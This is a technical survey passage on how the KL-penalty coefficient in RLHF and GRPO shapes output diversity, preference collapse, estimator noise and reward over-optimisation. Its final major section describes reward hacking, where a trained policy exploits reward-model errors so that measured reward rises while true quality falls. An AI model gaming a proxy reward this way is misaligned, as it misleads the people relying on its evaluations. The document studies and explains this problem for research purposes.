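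The account comes from problems in which the model can't match its target. One example is fitting a single bell curve to a target made of two equal bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reverse KL is smallest when the fitted curve sits on one of the peaks, where it is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is smallest when the fitted curve has the target's overall mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3.04. The target has almost no probability near 0, and only about a third of the fitted curve's samples fall within 1 unit of either peak, compared with 95% of the target's. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses this kind of example for distillation, with a two-mode teacher and a student limited to one mode.

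If the model can represent any distribution, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum. Each reaches zero only when the model equals the target, so minimising either one recovers all the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show this by fitting two kinds of model to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve behaves as the usual account predicts, but a model with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome finds both peaks whichever divergence is minimised. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about policies stored as a table of probabilities.

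*TMPO* (2026), on training diffusion models, makes a more formal case for the forward KL using Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no output's probability can differ from its target by more than √(KL/2). A small forward KL therefore guarantees that the policy covers every mode. The inequality also holds for the reverse KL, so a small reverse KL from the same target gives the same guarantee. *TMPO* also argues that under the reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty, but if the target has two equal modes, the collapsed policy has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, which is a penalty of 0.69 × beta in units of reward. At a beta of 0.001 the penalty is only 0.0007, which noise in training could easily hide, but the optimum still includes both modes.

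A language model is much closer to the flexible case than to the single bell curve, since it can give several unrelated answers to one prompt. Its training is imperfect, though, so the direction of the KL may still matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one on the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It suggests that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. That fits the usual account, but the two penalties also have different optima, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that from the effect of differences in training.

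### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is E[r] − beta × KL(reference || policy). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits this into a reward term and a term that trains the policy to imitate the reference model. Moving a tiny amount of probability between two answers no longer changes the objective only when r(y) + beta × reference(y)/q(y) is the same for both. Calling that constant Λ and solving for q gives

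forward optimum(y) = beta × reference(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, and its value is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has no exponential, but answers with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. Applied to the four answers above, the two penalties select these distributions:

| Beta | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
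| 1 | Forward KL | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | Reverse KL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

At a beta of 0.1, D gets 71% of the probability under the forward penalty and 13% under the reverse penalty. The two penalties measure different things, so the same beta doesn't mean the same strength. Still, the forward penalty doesn't guarantee an even spread. As beta approaches zero, the probability of weaker answers falls only in proportion to beta under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. At a beta of 0.001, B keeps a probability of 0.2% under the forward penalty and about 5 × 10^−86 under the reverse penalty.

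GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty isn't equivalent to minimising the forward KL from any fixed target h to the policy q. The derivative of KL(h || q) with respect to q(y) is −h(y)/q(y). The derivative of the penalised reward is r(y) + beta × reference(y)/q(y), where r(y) isn't divided by q(y). Except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the two can match only if h changes with the policy.

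Minimising the forward KL from the usual optimum would mean supervised training on samples from that optimum, but nobody can sample from it directly. Methods that sample many answers, keep the high-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them can be seen as approximating this. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, add that GRPO may have accidentally used a forward-KL penalty. Its KL estimate averages to the reverse KL, but the gradient of that estimate, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the gradient of the forward KL.

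### Preference collapse

When the reward comes from human comparisons, the ratio formula describes how the optimum treats disagreement among raters. An accurate reward model's score gap between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If a share p of raters prefer it, dividing the gap by beta raises their odds to the power 1/beta:

optimum odds = reference odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/beta)

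*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for both RLHF and DPO. It puts the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power, 1/beta, is between 10 and 100. When two answers have equal reference probabilities and raters split 80/20 between them, a beta of 0.1 gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.9999%. A 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at a beta of 0.1 and 98/2 at 0.01. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this distortion preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences.

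Slocum and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which people's views split 55, 20, 15 and 10%. If rewards reflected those shares exactly and the reference model gave each option equal probability, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.5 would give them probabilities of 81, 11, 6 and 3%. At a beta of 0.1, the leading option would have more than 99.99%. The same thing happens with choices nobody feels strongly about, such as which of two synonyms to use. It can also affect problem-solving. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would try coordinates about once in 59 attempts, even on a problem that needs them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that errors in combining raters' judgements can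 grow in the same way, even if they look minor in the reward model.

The optimum reproduces the raters' split when beta is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. For a single pair, a different beta can compensate for an uneven reference model. With L for the raters' log-odds and M for the reference model's, the two match when

beta = L / ( L − M )

If raters split 70/30 between two answers and the reference model splits 60/40, beta has to be 1.9 for the trained model to match the raters. If the reference model splits 40/60, beta has to be 0.68. If the reference model splits 80/20, no positive beta works, because the majority's answer is already too common and any reward in its favour makes it more common. Since each pair of answers needs its own beta, Xiao and colleagues conclude that matching the raters in general requires a beta of 1 and a uniform reference model.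 No usable language model is uniform, because a uniform model would give nonsense the same probability as sensible text.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how unevenly reference models spread probability between answers. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated the first answer's share of each pair's combined probability. This share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that answer length is part of the reason, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. This shows a large imbalance between individual texts, but many texts, short and long, can express the same opinion, so the balance between opinions depends on the total probability of the texts expressing each one.

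Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues consider this family of measures, which average a function of the policy/reference ratio and include both directions of KL. In each case the optimum multiplies the reference probability by some function of the reward, so the reference model's imbalance remains. They propose a different penalty that targets the raters' split directly. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for policies that represent the population of evaluators proportionally.

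A beta below 1 can also correct a reward model that understates preferences. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards are often poorly calibrated, and that dividing them by beta may bring them closer to the true preferences. For example, if the reward differences between answers are half the true log-odds, a beta of 0.5 corrects them. An overconfident reward model needs a beta above 1. The argument therefore supports calibrating the reward, but it supports a beta of 0.01 only if the reward model understates the log-odds by a factor of 100.

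A stronger objection is that some disagreement isn't worth reproducing. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference data they use, and that much of this is probably random error. Amplifying the majority answer then removes some of the error, as a majority vote would. If 20% of raters choose a wrong answer by mistake, a policy that matched the raters would give that answer 20% of the time. A split over income inequality can produce the same reward gap as a split caused by careless reading, and the same beta applies to both.

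## Why trained models concentrate more than the formula predicts

When several correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions at every positive beta. Trained models often concentrate much more heavily on a few of those answers. Sometimes the model can't represent the optimal policy, and even when it can, training may produce a different one. In some code, the penalty also has a different effect from the penalty in the objective.

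### The "1 or 2" task

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simple test of what happens to equally good answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and put its choice between answer tags. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained with betas of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, using several random seeds, and most runs reached an average reward of about 1.

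All but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model favoured before training, and the rest settled on 2. Under the optimal policy, 1 would stay more likely than 2 by the same ratio as before training, so the formula can't explain a run that ends on 2.

The other arm of the experiment used MARA, the method that adjusts rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers equal probability. Many of these runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often, and they learned the format just as well. In both arms, doubling an answer's probability lowers its net reward by beta × log 2, so the resistance to collapse is equally strong. The arms differ only in the balance point, which is the reference model's ratio in the standard arm and an even split with MARA. MARA's success therefore suggests that the model's initial preference for 1 contributed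 to the collapse of the standard runs, though the runs that settled on 2 must have done so for another reason.

### When the model can't represent the optimum

As beta shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect answers removed. A language model writes one token at a time, so to match the filtered model it must weight each token by the chance that the finished answer will be correct. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can do this. Repeating one memorised answer is much easier, since the model only has to learn one next token at each position.

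If the optimum is out of reach, the objective still ranks the policies that the model can represent. With a 0-or-1 reward, one policy scores higher than another when

gain in correctness > beta × increase in KL from the reference model

The difference in KL between any two policies doesn't depend on beta, so as beta falls, even a small gain in correctness eventually outweighs the penalty for a higher KL. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers. The reference model gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two incorrect ones 0.25 each. The filtered model therefore gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares three other policies. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

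| Policy | Probabilities of the correct answers | Correct | Total variation distance from the filtered model | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 2.30 |

The concentrated policy is correct 5 percentage points more often than the varied one, and its KL is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher at any beta below 0.05/0.78, or 0.064. Below 0.038, even the policy that always gives the same answer scores higher than the varied one. The filtered model would score higher than all three at these betas, but the argument concerns models that can't represent it.

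Dymetman then trained a policy small enough that everything could be calculated exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. That makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. In one run, at a beta of 0.5, the policy spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At 0.2 it put 97% on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. At 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone.

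He repeated the experiment with 8 randomly generated reference models, which were correct between 25% and 42% of the time. At a beta of 0.02, the trained policies were correct 99.6% of the time on average. Their total variation distance from the filtered model averaged 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the closest bigram policies he could find. Their entropy averaged 0.23 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model in the single run. Their forward KL from the filtered model averaged 5.86, compared with 0.95 for the bigram policies that minimise it.

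Of those closer policies, the ones with the lowest forward KL were correct only 43% of the time. A bigram policy has to lose some variety here to be always correct. Its middle token must determine the last token and therefore the first, so it can produce at most three different sequences.

A policy limited to three sequences can still have an entropy of 1.10 nats, well above the 0.23 that training reached. For example, a bigram policy could always begin and end with 0 and vary the middle token. It would always be correct, and with the right proportions it would have a lower KL from the reference model than a policy that always writes 000, so it would score higher at every positive beta. The final collapse from three sequences to one therefore came from the training process, not from the model's limits.

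Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. When he gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model, but the policy still collapsed when trained at a low beta. The early gains from correctness were so steep that the policy moved towards a single answer before it could get close to the filtered model. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering beta in stages.

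A larger beta counters a limited model's pressure to concentrate, but it also allows more errors. At a beta of 0.5, at least ten of the 19 or so sequences in Dymetman's run had to be incorrect. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in language models, because the bigram policy can't reproduce its reference model, whereas in RLHF the policy starts as an exact copy.

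### Early leads grow

Training can also narrow a policy that is able to represent the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

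p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. The factor p appears because a policy samples each outcome in proportion to its probability, so a common outcome gets more updates than a rare one.

With a 0-or-1 reward, every correct answer has the same advantage, 1 − m, where m is the share of answers that are correct. The rate for two correct answers is then (1 − m) × (p(i) − p(j)), so whichever is more common pulls further ahead. The earlier example had a reference model that was correct 20% of the time, with a common, a less common and a rare method. Giving each method its own logit, and one more to all the incorrect answers, the equation can be solved with no KL penalty. The table shows each method's share of the correct answers as training proceeds:

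| Correct overall | Common method | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.4% |

The filtered model would have kept the shares in the first row. Most of the narrowing happens while the policy is still learning to be correct, because the factor 1 − m shrinks towards zero as the errors disappear. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, and their equation does eventually produce it if one answer starts ahead, but the last stage is slow. GRPO speeds up that stage by dividing advantages by their standard deviation. When 99% of answers are correct, the division raises a correct answer's advantage from 0.01 to 0.10.

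Sinha and colleagues also used GRPO to train a policy to move across a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 routes to one end point and 7 to the other, so a policy that used all the routes equally would reach the first 83% of the time. The trained policy reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its attempts went to the first, despite a bonus for entropy. In text, an answer with many possible wordings could similarly start out more likely than an answer with few.

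In another experiment, they trained Gemma 3 4B to propose block structures that matched a given view from above. GRPO with a KL penalty found 32% of the valid structures. A variant that divides each reward by how often the outcome appears in the sampled group found 90%. Both versions used the same model, so the model's limits can't explain why GRPO found so few.

### Chance and rare answers

The exact gradient would leave two equally common answers tied. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited sample, so one answer gets ahead by luck and its lead grows. In a small simulation with three equally rewarded correct tokens, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows GRPO settling on one of them even when all three start equally likely. An uneven start makes the collapse faster and its outcome more predictable. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025)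 proves a general version of this result for a policy choosing among several equally good options and one bad one. With no KL penalty and a small enough learning rate, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, end up on a single good option with probability 1.

Once an answer becomes rare, training has few chances to bring it back. If a policy gives an answer with probability 0.001, that answer appears in only about one in 16 groups of 64 samples. In the others, nothing reinforces it directly, while its competitors continue to gain. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct answer with a higher starting probability is at least as likely to become more probable in training. These unequal chances of being reinforced change the ratios between correct answers. The paper also finds that the size of the gain is proportional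 to the starting probability, and describes this as a second bias, but a proportional gain multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor and so leaves their ratios unchanged, as the optimum does.

A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each answer, so an update that reinforces one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together under such updates. On a set of mathematics problems, answers with the same solution method reinforced one another much more than answers with different methods. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GRPO and two of its variants move almost all the probability for a question onto one strategy. The proof requires the accuracy to stay strictly between 0 and 1 and makes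 specific assumptions about the learning rate and answer length.

In their experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models rose and later fell abruptly, even in some runs with a KL penalty. They attribute the fall to the loss of strategies. Before accuracy fell, the gradients of different sampled answers became more closely aligned, as their theory predicts, but this order doesn't rule out other causes. They did not see the same fall on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and they attribute this to the small number of possible answers.

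### How much a larger beta helps

The KL penalty raises the reward for answers that have become rarer than in the reference model and lowers it for answers that have become more common. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer and the gradients are exact, the optimum is the only distribution without zero probabilities at which the updates stop. A larger beta strengthens the pull towards this optimum, so it counteracts collapse.

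At common values of beta, the pull is weak. Suppose an answer should have a probability of 5% but has fallen to 0.1%. At a beta of 0.001, its bonus is about 0.004, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. The policy also has to sample the answer before training can reinforce it. At a beta of 0.1, the bonus would be 0.39, but the answer would still appear in only one group in 16. A larger beta is therefore better at preventing an answer from becoming rare than at restoring one that already is.

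Sinha and colleagues say the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues go further and argue that no fixed penalty can always prevent collapse. Their proof assumes that the best strategy's effective reward exceeds the second best's by a margin that is large compared with beta. The ratio formula already implies that the optimum is concentrated in that case. The proof doesn't cover exactly tied strategies. The best evidence on those is the "1 or 2" task, where raising beta from 0.001 to 0.03 did not reliably keep both answers.

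Nor can a larger beta correct an uneven reference model, since even successful training would only reproduce its proportions.

### Noise in the KL estimate

The arguments so far assume that the code applies the intended penalty, but the usual estimate of the KL, the average log-ratio, can vary a lot from one sample to the next. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces this variation using a technique called Rao-Blackwellisation. At each position in a sampled answer, its estimator calculates the exact KL over all possible next tokens, whereas the usual one uses only the token that the policy chose.

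Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The usual estimate is 1.10 if the policy picks the first token and −0.69 if it picks the second. The exact calculation gives 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.38, whichever token the policy picks. The model has already computed these probabilities to choose a token, so the exact calculation takes little extra computation. The earlier tokens are still sampled, so some noise remains.

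Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, whose KL from its reference model was about 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the new estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the usual one. A third estimator, which applies GRPO's formula to whole answers, did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. It contains the ratio reference/policy, which becomes enormous for an answer that the reference model gives fairly often and the policy almost never does. Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to these ratios and the low average to numerical instability. GRPO itself applies the formula to one token at a time, where the ratios are usually less extreme.

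In five reinforcement learning runs with each estimator, the usual one led to widely varying rewards and KL values, while the new one gave consistently high rewards at a moderate KL. A second experiment compared 18 models trained with each estimator at betas between 0.01 and 0.1. The new estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95% of such models with a KL below 5. Both estimators are correct on average, so the difference comes from noise alone. These experiments used a small model on an easy task, but they show that two runs with the same beta can end up with quite different policies. Raising beta doesn't solve the problem, because it multiplies the noise along with the penalty.

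### Penalties with the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of the KL can still produce the wrong update. The KL depends on the policy through both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. A program that differentiates the estimate while treating the sampled answers as fixed includes only the effect through the log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that several open-source releases do this, and that it usually gives the wrong gradient.

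For the plain log-ratio, the error removes the penalty entirely. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the log-ratio is just the gradient of log policy(y). Its average over the policy's own answers is

sum over y of policy(y) × gradient of log policy(y) = gradient of the sum of policy(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

The penalty therefore has no effect on average at any beta, and doubling beta only doubles the noise the penalty adds. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that the same log-ratio gives the correct gradient on average when the code subtracts it from the reward, as the OpenAI implementations did.

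GRPO's penalty is another case, since its average gradient is that of the forward KL. This isn't necessarily worse for variety. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two one-token answers, A and B, and the policy has moved to 0.999 for A. The gradient with respect to the gap between their logits is 0.007 for the reverse KL and 0.499 for the forward KL, so on average GRPO's penalty pushes back towards B about 70 times as hard as the intended reverse KL would. But nearly all of that push comes from samples of B, each weighted by a ratio of 500, and the penalty does almost nothing in the groups without one, which are the majority. Raising beta strengthens the average push, but it also makes the rare large updates larger.

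Amini and colleagues restore the missing part of the gradient by multiplying each answer's KL estimate by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio equals 1 when the answer is sampled, so the estimate's value doesn't change, but its gradient now includes the effect of giving that answer more or less often.

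## What the coefficient does when the reward is an imperfect proxy

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, and it is wrong about some answers even when the penalty is computed correctly. Lowering beta moves probability towards high-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. Past some point, the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

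If the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, the formula for the optimum becomes

optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp( quality(y)/beta ) × exp( error(y)/beta ) / Z

Beta divides both the quality and the error in the proxy reward, so a smaller beta amplifies both. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the effect of the error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are good, with a true quality of 1. One in 10,000 has a true quality of −1 but contains a trick that exploits an error in the reward model. The rest are ordinary, with a true quality of 0. The reward model scores good and ordinary answers correctly but gives answers with the trick a score of 1.5.

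| Beta | Good answers | Tricks | Measured reward | True quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 1.06 | 0.74 | 2.81 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 1.48 | −0.91 | 8.73 |

As 1/beta grows, the optimum's measured reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of that reward. True quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and measured reward. Lowering beta therefore improves quality only while the better answers among those the policy currently gives tend to score higher. In the example, this stops being true near a beta of 0.165, where true quality peaks at 0.94. Ordinary answers are down to 2% by then, so lowering beta further mostly shifts probability from good answers to tricks, which the reward model scores higher.

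### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a lot of human labelling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy, mostly using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

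The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score's gain:

reinforcement learning: d × ( a − b × log d )

best-of-N sampling: d × ( a − b × d )

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and his co-authors chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

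Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the error is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality, so quality never declines as the score rises. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

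The researchers varied beta in a separate set of runs. At a given KL, changing beta made no measurable difference to the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. This fits the theory of the reward-KL curve, which guarantees the highest proxy reward for each KL but guarantees nothing about true quality. The researchers warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

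### Tests on newer models

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation.

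In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to train Llama and Qwen policies with GRPO. When the Qwen3 judge scored responses without reasoning first, the policy's training reward kept rising while its gold score eventually fell. KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, which agrees with the 2022 result.

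That sweep doesn't rule out a benefit from a stronger penalty. GRPO rescales rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy still multiplies the odds of a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one by about 22,000 for each standard deviation between their rewards.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report reward hacking with learned reward models, model judges and even rule-based rewards for mathematics, where the policy can focus too much on the required format. They got better results by penalising large gradients than by penalising KL. They reason that a proxy tends to be wrong where a small change to an answer produces a large jump in reward. They also tried lowering beta on a schedule, which worked better than a fixed beta but not as well as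 periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All these experiments use KL to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, but a small KL does not rule out a large proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily large gain in proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

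The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of answers scoring above it to c/t. Those answers then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / p(t) )

where p(t) is their probability under the reference model. With c at 10, the cost depends on the tail:

| Threshold t | New probability of answers above t | KL if p(t) = 1/t³ | KL if p(t) = exp(−t) |
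|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The third column shows a heavy-tailed case, where the KL approaches zero as t grows. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference model in about one answer in 100,000, so a user would notice no improvement. If true quality is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's. The fourth column shows a light-tailed case, where any policy that gains 10 has a KL of at least 7.6 nats.

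With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/beta) over the reference model's answers, is infinite at every positive beta. The KL-penalized objective therefore has no optimum, even with a larger beta.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and his co-authors say that whether training reaches one depends on the training dynamics. In the last row of the table, the reference model gives the extreme answers with a probability of 10^−18, so ordinary training would never sample one to reinforce. A language model with a length limit also has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and the theorem describes it only approximately.

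If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering beta does not reduce average quality, because exp(error/beta) has the same average at every level of quality. The optimum therefore reweights quality just as it would with a perfect reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if quality has no upper limit, its average under the optimum grows without limit as beta approaches zero.

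Two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found none that gave a high reward for a small KL divergence. Using the best of these texts in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme rewards may exist.

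If errors are usually light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the cause is a dependence of errors on quality. Such errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is noisy for answers of middling quality but exact for the rest. Among answers with extremely high proxy scores, average quality is zero, because only answers in the noisy middle can get such scores. The trick in the first table is a simpler case, since the one overrated answer is also the worst.

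### Penalising large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL too weakly penalizes answers that become far more common than they were in the reference model. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, while KL averages the log of that ratio. If an answer makes up 1% of the policy's output and is 1,000 times as common as in the reference model, it adds 0.07 to the KL and 10 to the average ratio.

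The case for using the ratio comes from how reward models learn. A reward model trained on the reference model's answers can be accurate on those answers and wrong elsewhere. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much worse it can get:

average error under the policy ≤ √( average ratio under the policy × mean squared error under the reference model )

Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a million by 10 points and is otherwise exact. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is only 0.01. If the policy gives the overrated answers 10% of the time, its average error is 1. The KL is only 1.06 nats, but the average ratio is 10,000, so the inequality limits the average error to almost exactly 1. The same inequality rules out the previous theorem's policies with vanishing penalties whenever the reward has a finite variance. In the last row of that table, the heavy-tailed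 policy has a KL of 0.0003 and an average ratio of about 100 million.

With both penalties, the ratio z between the optimum's probability for an answer and the reference model's satisfies

z + log z = ( reward − constant ) / beta

For large z, the logarithm is small compared with z, so the ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, KL alone allows a ratio of up to about 22,000, and the combined penalty allows about 9. In DPO, using the combined penalty means replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its log.

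Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the combined penalty with a safe answer worth 0.5, a rare excellent answer worth 1 and other answers worth 0. The preference data contain neither the excellent answer nor an equally rare bad one, so the reward model can swap their scores. In a version of this example, the safe answer starts with a probability of 50% and the two rare answers with 5% each. At a beta of 0.1, the KL penalty alone raises the bad answer's probability to 94%, and true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With the combined penalty, the bad answer's probability rises only to 26%, and true reward increases to 0.36.

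A fairer comparison gives each penalty its own best beta. In the first table of this section, no beta gets true quality above 0.94 with KL alone, but the combined penalty reaches 0.996 at a beta of 0.05. The combined penalty still fails when beta is very small, and near 0.0001 the trick has half the probability. Choosing beta is also still difficult, because the value that gives the strongest guarantee depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

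### Better rewards and smaller coefficients

If a low beta is harmful because of proxy error, it should do less harm with a more accurate reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested this on a 13-billion-parameter policy, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same preference data. With the smaller reward model, average performance over 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as beta shrank. With the larger one, performance was more robust and was better at a lower beta. They chose a beta of 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

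Part of that difference could come from the scale of the rewards, which the experiments did not normalise. The best result was an average of 62.8 with the larger model and 62.2 with the smaller, a small difference that scale can't explain.

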